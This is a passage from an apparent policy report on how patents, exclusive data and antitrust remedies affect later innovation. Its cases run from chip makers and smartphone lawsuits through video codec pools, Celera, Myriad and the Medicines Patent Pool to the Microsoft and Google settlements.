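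Manufacturers responded by patenting inventions they already had. One increased its patent applications from about 100 in 1993 to over 650 in 1996 on a fairly stable research budget. Hall and Ziedonis also followed 34 established companies. From 1979 to 1983, companies with more plant and equipment per employee did not patent more than others of the same size and research spending. From 1989 to 1993, the estimates imply that a company with twice as much per employee received almost 50 percent more patents. Meanwhile, the link between patents and research spending nearly disappeared.

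The economists Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner instead attributed the wider American patent boom to more productive research, partly due to better management and automation. That may be true of other industries, but it does not explain why the companies with the most expensive factories increased their patenting most. Citations to chip patents fell slightly compared with citations to other manufacturing patents, which would fit a rush to patent minor inventions, but Hall and Ziedonis consider this weak evidence.

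### Who gets left out

Large chip makers mostly settle their patent claims against each other through broad cross-licences. Patents are so hard to value that some negotiators just count them, which gives companies a reason to patent trivial inventions. A newcomer without patents has to pay in cash. One executive estimated that a new manufacturer would need to spend $100 million to $200 million on licences for basic manufacturing principles, without receiving any technology it could use. This is a serious barrier to entry, since it would add 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a $1 billion factory.

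Companies that only designed chips did better. They paid other firms to make the chips, so they had no factory for a patent owner to shut down. They used patents to protect small specialised markets and to attract venture capital. Hall and Ziedonis estimate that design firms founded after 1982 patented almost five times as much as comparable companies. Many design firms entered the industry after 1986. Stronger patents probably helped them, but they also needed a standard manufacturing process and contract factories, which became available in the same years.

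The study leaves out some of the largest patent owners, including IBM, Motorola and Toshiba, because their research budgets also covered many other products. Still, it suggests that if established companies in such an industry can use AI to produce patents cheaply, and negotiators keep counting patents, newcomers will have to pay more even if few of the additional patents matter.

### The smartphone lawsuits

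Google's Android software ran on phones from many manufacturers, and by July 2011, 45 patent suits involved Android, according to an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Apple, Microsoft and four others team-up to buy Nortel patents* (2011). The analyst thought no major company in the industry needed patents more than Google did.

Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, auctioned about 6,000 patents and applications. Google opened with a bid of $900 million. Apple, Microsoft, Research In Motion (the maker of the BlackBerry), Sony, Ericsson and EMC won with a joint bid of $4.5 billion, according to NDTV's *Judges in US, Canada approve Nortel patents sale*. They paid about $750,000 for each patent or application. In August 2011, Google agreed to pay $12.5 billion for the phone maker Motorola Mobility, which had about 17,000 patents and 6,800 applications.

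The Department of Justice cleared both purchases in February 2012. It reasoned that Microsoft and Research In Motion had too few phone customers to gain much by blocking their rivals, and would lose royalties if they tried. Apple and Google had more to gain, but Motorola was already suing its competitors aggressively, so the department did not expect a change of owner to make much difference.

The largest dispute was between Apple and Samsung. The two filed more than 50 lawsuits against each other in at least 20 countries, according to Fortune (2015). In the main American case, which Apple brought in 2011, they argued for seven years over how much Samsung owed:

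| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | First jury verdict | Just over $1 billion |
| 2013 | Total after a partial retrial | $930 million |
| December 2015 | Samsung agrees to pay, but continues its appeal | $548 million |
| May 2018 | Verdict in another retrial | $539 million |
| June 2018 | Settlement | Undisclosed |

These amounts overlap, so they should not be added together. Carrier Management (2018) reported that Apple asked for about $1 billion at the last trial, while Samsung argued for $28 million. According to Verdict, $533.3 million of the award was for three design patents, which covered the phone's rounded corners, rim and grid of icons. Apple received only $5.3 million for the two patents on how the phone worked.

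The lawsuits seem to have had little effect on which companies led the market. At the end of 2011, Android had about 46 percent of American smartphone users, Apple 30 percent, Research In Motion 15 percent and Microsoft 6 percent. Apple and Samsung were still the world's two biggest smartphone makers when they settled, according to Inquirer Technology's *Apple, Samsung settle lengthy iPhone patent battle* (2018). By then Research In Motion, renamed BlackBerry, had stopped making its own phones and Microsoft had given up on its phone software, although both had helped to buy the thousands of patents Nortel held when it went bankrupt.

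The cost did not seriously weaken the leaders either. Samsung made an operating profit of more than $30 billion in 2013. Smaller manufacturers could not have absorbed such costs as easily, and Android phone makers were already paying royalties to dozens of patent owners. Market shares cannot show how many companies stayed out of the business because of these costs.

### Promises to license

A phone can connect to any network because manufacturers follow common technical standards, such as 4G and Wi-Fi. A standard-essential patent is a patent that anyone following a standard must infringe. Once an industry has adopted the standard, the patent's owner can demand excessive licence fees from every manufacturer that follows it.

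Most organisations that write standards therefore ask participating companies to promise to license essential patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (FRAND, often called RAND in the United States). The promise does not set a price or establish whether a patent is really essential. According to Boston University, Mark Lemley and Timothy Simcoe found that courts were more likely to uphold patents declared essential than other patents, but much less likely to find that anyone had infringed them. One reason was that companies whose business is buying and enforcing patents had brought some of the weaker claims.

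In 2010 Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25 percent of the price of products that used Motorola's patents on H.264, a standard for compressing video. On a $500 laptop, that would have been $11.25. Microsoft sued Motorola for breaking its promise to license the patents on reasonable terms. In April 2013 Judge James Robart estimated the royalty the two companies would have agreed to if they had negotiated in good faith under that promise.

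Robart started from a patent pool for the same standard, which charged up to 20 cents a unit. If Motorola had joined the pool, its share would have been 0.185 cents for each Microsoft product. Pool members could also use each other's patents, and Robart valued that benefit at twice their royalties, so he tripled Motorola's share to get a rate of 0.555 cents. This was about one two-thousandth of what Motorola had wanted for the laptop. An appeals court upheld his decision in 2015.

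A pool's rate is a convenient starting point because many companies have accepted it, but it may be too low. Pool members that also make products may prefer low royalties, and owners of the most valuable patents may stay out. Streaming Media's *A Video Codec Licensing Update* puts $0.20 at the low end of the range. The judge could set a rate only because both companies had agreed to let him. When Roku, which makes streaming devices, asked a court in Massachusetts for a worldwide rate, the court refused because it lacked jurisdiction, according to michael7924 in *VDP Pool Faces First Challenge as Snap Sues Dolby, Access Advance*.

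### Why antitrust law rarely enforces the promise

Qualcomm sells modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns many patents that are essential to the network standards. It sold chips only to phone makers that had licensed its patents, and it refused to license those patents to competing chip makers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Qualcomm in 2017. It argued that phone makers accepted excessive royalties because they could not risk losing Qualcomm's chips. Phone makers owed these royalties even on phones with a competitor's chip, so the FTC saw the royalties as a surcharge on competing chips.

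A trial judge agreed in 2019 and ordered Qualcomm to renegotiate its licences, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed her decision in August 2020. It held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its competitors, and that its royalties did not distort competition between chip makers because phone makers paid the same amount whichever chip they used. If Qualcomm had broken a FRAND promise, the companies it harmed could sue under contract or patent law.

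This makes it much harder for the government to obtain something like the Xerox decree when a company charges too much for essential patents. A customer can still sue under the contract, as Microsoft did, but most small companies cannot afford years of litigation over a fraction of a cent per unit. The Justice Department's view is now similar to the Ninth Circuit's. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Backs Limits on Antitrust in Standardized Tech Patent Fights* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the department argued in a suit by Samsung that patent and contract law are the best way to settle such disputes. It had also intervened in a suit by Disney, which accuses the patent owner InterDigital of monopolising video compression technology.

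### One video pool, then three

In video compression, owners of essential patents have formed one main pool for some standards and several for others. Televisions and DVD players in the 1990s needed the MPEG-2 standard. An independent expert reviewed about 8,000 patent abstracts and 800 patents to find the essential ones, and nine owners agreed to license theirs through the company MPEG LA.

Under the safeguards described in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Approves Proposal for Joint Licensing of Patents* (1997), an independent expert would settle disputes over which patents were essential, to keep substitutes out of the MPEG-2 pool. Each patent was also available separately from its owner. According to a Department of Justice letter, licensees were free to develop alternative technologies and owed royalties only if they used the patents. The pool charged $4.00 for each decoder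 until 2002, then $2.50, and eventually $0.35, according to Via LA's *MPEG-2*. Hundreds of companies took licences, including Nintendo and the supermarket chain Lidl.

Owners of patents on HEVC, a 2013 video coding standard, formed three pools. A manufacturer generally needed patents from all of them, so the pools had the same problem as separate owners of complementary patents. IPWatchdog's *High Efficiency Video Coding* (2018) counted 993 families of patents relevant to HEVC, and only about a third were in the pools, so even a company that joined all three did not get everything.

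The three pools together charged an estimated $2.07 or more per unit. Unified Patents, an organisation that challenges patents on behalf of its members, calculated that $0.08 to $0.28 would have been fair. It represents companies that want lower fees, so its estimate may be low, but even four times its upper figure is only $1.12. In Managing IP's *Patent pool pricing doubts delayed HD video tech rollout says general counsel*, a company lawyer said that uncertainty over prices had delayed the standard's adoption.

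### The free alternative

Google, Netflix and other large technology companies responded by developing their own standard, AV1, which they released in 2018 through the Alliance for Open Media. Members promised not to charge for their patents. A free substitute limits what patent pools can charge for other standards, because companies will pay for a new standard only as much as it saves them compared with their next best option. IPWatchdog's *HEVC Royalty Stacking and Uncertainty Threaten VVC Adoption* (2021) cites an estimate by Unified Patents that a successful AV1 could halve the royalties for VVC, the successor to HEVC.

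But members could license only their own patents for free. In March 2026 Dolby sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat, over AV1 and HEVC. Dolby said it had promised neither free licences nor FRAND terms for AV1. Streaming Learning Center's *When There's No FRAND* explains that, if this is right, a court does not have to keep Dolby's AV1 royalties within FRAND limits. The companies that designed AV1 to avoid royalties may therefore have left its users less protected against some patent owners than HEVC users are.

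Several groups now charge for AV1. Access Advance, which runs one of the HEVC pools, offers streaming companies a licence that covers AV1, HEVC and two other standards. Meta, a member of the Alliance, took this licence in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Meta takes up licence for Access Advance VDP patent pool*. Meta may have wanted the licence mainly for the other standards, so taking it does not prove that Meta expected to lose a lawsuit over AV1. The Alliance for Open Media (2026) released a successor, AV2, in June, again under a royalty-free policy. In August, Access Advance (2026) invited patent owners to discuss a paid pool for devices and software that use AV1 or AV2.

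The HEVC pools are consolidating. In December 2025 Access Advance bought the company that administered the former MPEG LA pool for HEVC and VVC. Its chief executive, Peter Moller, told ip fray's *Access Advance acquires Via Licensing Alliance's HEVC, VVC patent pools* (2025) that he wanted a single combined pool within a year, so that licensees would pay less and patent owners would earn more. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the complements model predicts the same result, provided the owners agree on one fee for the whole package and don't just share an administrator.

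Manufacturers can still refuse to pay. HP and Dell switched off hardware support for HEVC video on some laptops, apparently because a licence fee was due to rise from $0.20 to $0.24 per device (OSnews, *HP, Dell quietly disable HEVC on certain laptops*, 2025). But the higher prices have not deterred every company. Access Advance (2026) reported that 28 companies took licences from its HEVC pool in the first half of 2026.

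### Fewer injunctions and more patent reviews

Chip makers had started building up patents because they feared injunctions, the court orders that can stop production. For years, American courts issued one almost automatically when a patent owner won. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). Judges must now consider whether money would adequately compensate the owner, whether an injunction would cause disproportionate hardship and whether it would harm the public.

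Some critics feared that weaker patents would discourage invention. More than ten years later, a study by Simcoe and Filippo Mezzanotti found no sign that American innovation had suffered, according to Boston University. Mezzanotti separately compared companies that had faced a lot of patent litigation before the decision with companies that had faced little. Innovation increased more at the heavily litigated companies, which suggests that the threat of injunctions had been holding them back.

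The decision protects a newcomer much less when the patent owner is an established competitor. The law professor Christopher Seaman studied rulings from 2006 to 2013 and found that courts granted injunctions to only 16 percent of successful patent owners whose business was enforcing patents, but to 80 percent of all others. A company that is losing customers to an infringer can argue that money won't repair the damage. Xerox could have made this argument against almost any new copier company.

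The decision also does not apply abroad. In October 2026 a Brazilian court barred the electronics maker TCL from using HEVC in devices it makes, imports or offers for sale there, according to EconoTimes' *Brazil Court Bars TCL From Implementing HEVC in Two-Patent Dispute* (2026). *Codec Wars Get Real* (Ozer, 2026) reports that Disney stopped offering its highest picture quality in 11 European countries because of a patent dispute. A company that sells worldwide may therefore agree to a licence because of an injunction in one country, even if American courts would only have made it pay damages.

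Since 2012, companies have also been able to ask a panel of judges at the American patent office to cancel a patent because the invention was not new or was obvious. A review costs much less than a trial, and in most cases that reach a final decision, the judges cancel at least part of the patent. Challengers choose the patents they expect to defeat, so this does not mean that most patents are bad. The best evidence on whether cancelling patents leads to more invention comes from court cases, especially in medicine and electronics.

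Reviews offer little help against a patent thicket, since a company that got ten HEVC patent families cancelled would still face more than 900. The patent office can also refuse to start a review. According to michael7924, Snap and the television maker Hisense challenged several of Nokia's video patents, but the office turned down a number of their petitions. In January 2026 Nokia announced that Snap had taken a licence.

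## Genes and medicines: when exclusive rights held back research

Smartphone makers needed other companies' patents to sell a product, but a medical researcher may need a gene, mouse or data that someone else owns before she can even start work. Universities and companies patented many of these research inputs in the 1990s. In 1998 the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in *Science* that such patents could prevent more medical discoveries than they encouraged.

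### The anticommons

Heller and Eisenberg described an anticommons, in which so many owners can exclude others from a resource that hardly anyone uses it. This is the opposite of what economists call the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overuse a pasture because nobody can keep others out. A company developing a drug might need rights to gene fragments from a dozen owners, and a single refusal could end the project. An anticommons may therefore prevent a product from existing at all, whereas the problem in Shapiro's model of complementary patents is that separate owners charge too much.

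Heller and Eisenberg also worried about licences that gave the owner of a research tool rights over whatever scientists discovered with it. They doubted that patent pools would solve the problem, because universities and companies want different things from their patents, and because owners tend to overvalue their own.

A chapter of *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003) examined the warning through 70 interviews at universities and at biotechnology and drug companies. Fifteen years after the warning, surveys of researchers had still found little of the expected gridlock. But surveys can easily miss projects that nobody started, so economists looked for cases where similar research inputs had different owners.

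### Celera's two-year hold on the genome

One case is the sequencing of the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post their data online within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, started sequencing in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of the total, that only Celera had sequenced by then.

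Celera controlled these genes by contract. Anyone could look at the data for free after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for fuller access, and a company that wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a separate licence. Everyone knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003. Drug companies paid anyway because, as Venter put it, "They didn't want to wait for it."

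By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others. Part of this difference arose because the public project had given priority to genes of known medical value. The difference shrinks when Williams accounts for how much scientists had already published about each gene. She puts the remaining effect at 20 to 30 percent, although her estimates with these controls range from 12 percent for papers to 35 percent for whether a gene had any known link to a trait.

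Her most convincing comparison uses only Celera genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. Research on each group increased in the year its genes became public. The later group soon had as many new papers a year as the earlier one, but the extra year of restrictions seems to have left knowledge of what its genes did about a year behind until at least 2009.

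Williams suggests several reasons why companies did not simply buy licences. They usually negotiated with Celera only after making a discovery, when they had already spent the money and Celera could demand a higher price. They also had to reveal their idea to Celera, which was developing its own genetic tests and might copy it. Academics were free to use the data for non-commercial research, but one scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share it with her own graduate students.

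Some researchers may have switched to other genes, in which case total research fell by less than research on Celera's genes. The study also does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company announced its plans, the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. Williams suggests that a government could have kept this benefit by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

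Williams reports a similar result for genetically engineered mice. Fiona Murray and colleagues found that when DuPont's restrictions on certain mice ended, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to citations to papers on other mice.

### Why gene patents had less effect

Patents on genes seem to have done much less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, matched the exact gene sequences in American patent applications with later scientific research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison with other genes could hide any harm. Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others. Both methods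 suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research.

This is consistent with the Celera study, because a patent and a contract over data restrict different things. An applicant for a gene patent has to publish the sequence, so other scientists can read it, and patent owners rarely sue university laboratories over experiments. Celera's users had to accept its conditions before they saw any data. Williams also cites surveys which found that biomedical researchers chose different projects when they could not get data, software or materials. An AI developer that sets terms of use for its model has the same kind of control over access as Celera had.

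The studies also made different comparisons. A Celera gene became free by entering a public database that geneticists everywhere used, so some of the additional research may have happened because the data became easier to use. Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in failed ones. If researchers avoided every gene with a pending application, research on both groups would have fallen equally and the study would not have detected the drop.

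### Patents struck down by randomly chosen judges

Even if the average gene patent did no harm, a few patents may block a great deal of research. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) studied unusually valuable patents from all fields, whose owners had defended them before the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases. The court struck down at least part of the patent in 39 percent of the 1,357 decisions in their data, which run from 1983 to 2008.

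Comparing patents that judges struck down with ones that survived would be misleading, because owners fight harder for promising technologies, which other companies also want to build on. But a computer randomly assigns three judges to each case, and the most lenient judge voted against patents 24 percent of the time, while the strictest did so 76 percent of the time. If three judges each vote independently against 30 percent of patents, a majority will strike down about 22 percent. If they each vote against 70 percent, a majority will strike down about 78 percent. Galasso and Schankerman used the random assignment of judges to estimate the effect of losing a patent.

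In the five years after a court invalidated a patent, other companies' patents cited it about 50 percent more often than they otherwise would have. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that companies were developing new inventions rather than reacting to news of the case.

In theory, a patent could either help or hinder later inventors. Suppose a company must spend 60 to develop an improvement to a patented invention. Half of such improvements are worth 100 and half are worth 70, but the patent owner cannot tell which is which and makes the company a single offer. Any company would accept a fee of 10, but only one with an improvement worth 100 would pay 40. The owner asks for 40 because that earns it 20 on average instead of 10, and the less valuable half of the improvements are never developed.

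Without the patent, neither company needs a licence. But if both invest, each has only an even chance of winning the patent on the improvement, and both lose money on average, so each sometimes holds back. In Galasso and Schankerman's model, at least one of them invests about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under the patent. The patent does harm in this model when the owner misjudges what others could do with the invention. If the owner knew what each improvement was worth, it could always set an acceptable fee, and every improvement would happen.

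Such failures should be most common where a product needs patents from many owners, because negotiations can break down over each licence. Galasso and Schankerman found this pattern. They estimate that losing a patent raised later citations by 178 percent in computers and communications, 203 percent in electronics, and 320 percent in medical instruments and biotechnology. They found no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies.

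The results for individual fields are less certain than the general pattern. The effect disappears in a separate analysis of electronics patents, and the estimate for drug patents is too imprecise to rule out even a doubling of citations. The result for medical instruments is better supported, because companies also asked regulators to approve more new devices related to the invalidated patents.

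The size of the companies mattered even more. When a large company (more than 102 patents in the previous five years) lost a patent, citations to it from small companies (no more than about five patents) rose by about 520 percent. No other combination of company sizes showed a significant effect. The 520 percent figure has a huge margin of error, but most of the increase came from more small companies citing the patent rather than a few citing it more often. The likely reason, as in the chip industry, is that small companies have few patents to trade. Newcomers had also gained the most from Bell's free patents in 1956.

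These results apply only to the patents that reached such a decision, about 0.05 percent of those granted in the 1980s and 1990s, and most of these had no measurable blocking effect. As with the German chemical companies, the owners might have invested less if they had expected to lose their patents.

### Myriad's patents and Myriad's data

Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, enforced its gene patents much more aggressively than most owners did. It held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes with some variants that greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and it told other laboratories to stop testing for those variants. For more than a decade, Myriad was practically the only seller of full BRCA tests in the United States. A test cost more than $3,000, and patients had almost nowhere to go for a second opinion. Scientists still published thousands of papers on the two genes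 during this time, so the patents restricted testing much more than research.

In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* that nobody can patent a natural piece of DNA merely by isolating it. Companies could still patent certain synthetic DNA, but other laboratories could offer BRCA tests without it. Some announced tests almost immediately, one for $995. Myriad sued several over its remaining patents, but the courts refused to stop the sales, and Myriad settled the main cases in 2015.

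The ruling did not give the new competitors Myriad's data. A laboratory that finds an unusual variant has to judge whether it is dangerous, mostly by seeing the same variant in many patients and their relatives. Myriad's patents had brought it nearly every American patient for years, and it had tested about a million people. It reported that only about 3 percent of its tests found a variant it could not interpret, a much lower rate than many other laboratories had. Myriad had stopped contributing to the main public database of BRCA variants in the mid-2000s, and it kept its data as a trade secret after the ruling.

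Doctors and researchers began to rebuild this knowledge by asking clinics to remove patients' names from their Myriad reports and submit the results to ClinVar, a free government database. Several of Myriad's competitors also shared their results there. By 2015 a start-up was selling a test of 19 genes, including both BRCA genes, for $249. So the secret data did not keep competitors out of the market, but they had to pay to rediscover what Myriad already knew, and in the meantime some patients probably received less certain answers than Myriad could have given them.

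### The Medicines Patent Pool

In medicine, patent owners have also licensed their patents voluntarily. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the international health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, obtains licences from drug companies and passes them on to manufacturers of generic drugs, who sell cheap versions in low- and middle-income countries. Unlike the sewing machine pool, it exists to license patents to outsiders. It began with HIV drugs. Patients often take several of these in one pill, and each may have a different patent owner, so a manufacturer needs a licence for each drug.

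Without such a pool, a drug may reach poorer countries very late or not at all. An example from Galasso and Schankerman's 2022 presentation is the HIV drug etravirine, which American regulators approved in 2008. In 2015 it was still unavailable in three-quarters of the low-income countries of eastern Europe.

Galasso and Schankerman (2024), in *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries*, found that licensing of drugs for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis increased greatly as soon as a patent entered the pool. More generic manufacturers then entered these markets and sales rose, but by much less. Galasso and Schankerman attribute the difference to the pool's practice of bundling many countries into one licence. A manufacturer that wants to sell in ten countries may receive a licence for 90, and the other 80 count as licensed although it has no plans to supply them. Counting licences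 therefore greatly overstates how many patients the pool has helped.

The pool had an especially large effect in small countries outside sub-Saharan Africa, according to Schankerman and Galasso's 2020 draft. Negotiating a separate licence for a small country may cost more than the sales are worth, so a single licence covering several countries is particularly useful there, even if manufacturers don't use it in many of the others.

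The pool cannot force a company to take part, and patent owners negotiate which countries each licence covers. They often exclude middle-income countries where they expect to sell at higher prices. Pfizer's 2021 licence for its Covid-19 drug Paxlovid covered 95 countries with about 53 percent of the world's population, but not Brazil or China. The government of an excluded country can still issue a compulsory licence. Brazil issued one in 2007 for the HIV drug efavirenz, after failing to agree on a price with Merck, and imported a generic version from India.

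## Microsoft, Google and Nvidia: remedies based on access to data, interfaces and platforms

A patent licence helps a company that could make a product if the law allowed it, but software companies are rarely in this position. A competitor can often write its own database or search engine without the leader's patents. But the database has to work with the operating system that customers already use, and the search engine needs users and a record of their searches. Free patent licences did little for makers of telephone equipment while Bell controlled the local networks, and Myriad's competitors still lacked its data after it lost its gene patents. The remedies in the American cases against Microsoft and Google therefore dealt with data, default settings and interfaces (the rules programs use to exchange requests and information).

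### Microsoft's interfaces

In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system. Netscape's web browser and the programming language Java let developers write programs that could run on other operating systems too, so customers might eventually have stopped needing Windows. Microsoft responded by building its own browser into Windows and using contracts to keep computer makers and internet providers from promoting Netscape's.

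In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for applications such as Office. A year later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed the order. It agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly but faulted Jackson for holding no hearing on the remedy, not properly explaining his choice and secretly giving interviews to reporters during the case. Most of the companies courts had broken up were formed by mergers, the appeals judges noted, but Microsoft, unlike IG Farben, had always been a single company.

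The Justice Department dropped its effort to break up Microsoft and settled in November 2001. Under the settlement, Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for installing competing programs. It also had to license its communication protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange information with Microsoft's servers, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A competitor could then build a server that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did.

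Three software experts, known as the Technical Committee, monitored Microsoft and had access to its source code. They found the protocol documentation inadequate, and Microsoft had to rewrite much of it. Permission to use an interface doesn't help much without an accurate description of it, as American licensees had discovered with German chemical patents. The settlement was supposed to last five years from its approval in November 2002, but the court extended the protocol terms and oversaw the settlement until May 2011.

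### More patents, less profit

In *Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform*, Thatchenkery and Katila (2022) studied 78 American companies that sold software for running a business's computer systems. These companies' programs had to work with a server operating system, and Microsoft's Windows Server had about half of that market. Microsoft also competed with them directly, with about 15 percent of the market in databases and in developer tools, but less than 2 percent in security, network management and software that connects other programs. If the settlement restrained Microsoft, companies that sold databases and developer tools should have gained the most.

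They did invent more, obtaining about 4.2 more patents a year from applications made in 2002 to 2004, compared with companies in the other three markets. Companies with less than 10 percent of their market accounted for the gain. But return on sales (profit as a share of revenue) fell by 9.1 percentage points relative to the other companies, and new products did not increase to match the patents. The settlement did not bring in many new companies either. The number of privately owned companies fell by about 30 percent in databases and developer tools, against 20 percent elsewhere.

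Thatchenkery and Katila think Microsoft had been giving these companies more help than they realised. For example, it had offered a fast and reliable version of Java, but phased it out after investigators accused it of using that version to "kill cross-platform Java". Smaller companies then had to build more of their own tools and find more of their own customers. The loss of profit faded within ten years, but the increase in patents lasted.

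The size of the increase is uncertain. The main statistical model implies a rise of about 70 percent, which equals 4.2 patents a year only if these companies would otherwise have obtained about six. They averaged 3.4 before the settlement. The gains appear only in databases and developer tools, so other changes in those two markets after 2001 could have contributed. The result holds when Thatchenkery and Katila give more weight to frequently cited patents, which makes it less likely that the patents without products reflect the kind of defensive patenting seen in the chip industry.

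The study is better evidence about restraining Microsoft than about protocol licences, because the problems with the documentation continued long after 2004. Companies noticed the restraint. In the database and developer-tool markets, the share of companies that named Microsoft as a competitor in their annual reports fell from 91 to 66 percent, while in the other markets it fell from 66 to 60 percent.

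### Google's default deals

Most people use whichever search engine their phone or browser came with. Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default, according to Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. According to the California Lawyers Association, Google did this by locking up the main distribution channels, which excluded rivals such as Bing and DuckDuckGo.

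The default deals also gave Google more data on which results people choose. Search engines use this data to improve their results, and better results attract more users, whose searches produce more data. Mehta found that exclusive contracts had enlarged this advantage, so ending them would not be enough to remove it.

In September 2025 he nevertheless refused the harshest remedies. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he rejected a plan for a conditional sale of the Android operating system (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search*, 2025). He would not ban payments for default placement, because he expected a ban to harm the companies that received them. He also declined to make Google share its advertising data, since the government had not shown how this would increase competition. He wrote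 that judges "are neither economic nor industry experts". In *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*, Rinehart (2025) takes this remark as a sign of the limits of the government's case.

### Who gets Google's data

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (5 December 2025), Mehta explained the final terms. They require Google to share some of the data in its web index (its catalogue of web pages) and some records of what users searched for and how they responded to the results.

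Only a "Qualified Competitor" can receive the data. The company must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in or with Google's search markets. The Justice Department and the states decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee, and each company must requalify every year. Google had argued that without yearly checks, a company might abandon its plans and misuse the data. Recipients cannot sell or share the data without permission, but they can use it to improve their own search engines and AI assistants.

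Building a good search engine takes time even with this data, so Google also has to supply competitors with its search results in the meantime. It cannot charge them more than it charges other customers for the same service, or insist that they display the results as Google does. Competitors cannot resell the results or use them to train language models.

This remedy resembles the Xerox decree more than the Bell decree, because it gives competitors information as well as permission. It may mostly help companies that are already large. Mehta named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that would easily requalify, and Microsoft and OpenAI can easily afford to apply every year. A new company will have to show that it has security systems and a credible plan before it receives any data.

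### Yearly contracts and AI assistants

Google can still pay to be the default, but no such contract can last more than a year. Google's partners had usually renewed earlier contracts without seriously considering an alternative. Google also cannot make its payment for one default conditional on getting another. Apple, for example, could give Google the default in Safari's normal mode and sell the default in private browsing to another company.

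Annual bidding may not change the winner, because a monopolist can often outbid a newcomer, as in Gilbert and Newbery's model. The rule against all-or-nothing deals may therefore matter more than the one-year limit. Under that rule, a small competitor could bid for one part of one device instead of trying to replace Google everywhere.

Between the 2024 ruling and the remedies hearing, AI chatbots became serious competitors to search engines. Mehta wrote that the remedies had become as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to AI as about competition among search engines. Google objected that AI had not been part of the case against it. It wanted to be able to offer phone makers Google Maps only if they also distributed Gemini, its AI assistant. Mehta refused, because this would let Google repeat with Gemini what it had done illegally with search. The limits on default deals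 therefore also cover Gemini.

He limited the order's coverage of AI to products that answer questions on a wide range of subjects, because the government's definition would have included AI features in Google's photo and email services. An AI system that Google used only for its own research would fall outside his narrower definition, however far ahead of competitors' systems it was.

### The appeals

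According to FGS Global, the search remedies were due to start in early February 2026, 60 days after the final judgment, and to last six years. Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want the appeals court to end Google's payments to Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict, arguing that "[c]ompetition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

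The DOJ and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027. They also disagree about what the existing order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has complained to the trial court that enforcers are demanding measures beyond what Judge Mehta intended.

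Google also avoided a breakup in a separate case about the technology that places advertisements on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema had found an illegal monopoly there too, but in a decision released in September 2026 she ordered Google to change its conduct instead of ordering a sale. American agencies have now failed in all three recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

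Vaheesan (2026) objects in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that two judges found Google guilty and then let it keep the means it had used to exclude competitors. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. His objection is strongest on the default payments, which were the main subject of the search case and which Google may continue to make. It is weaker on Chrome, because selling the browser would not by itself give a competing search engine the data it lacks.

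### Nvidia and Hugging Face

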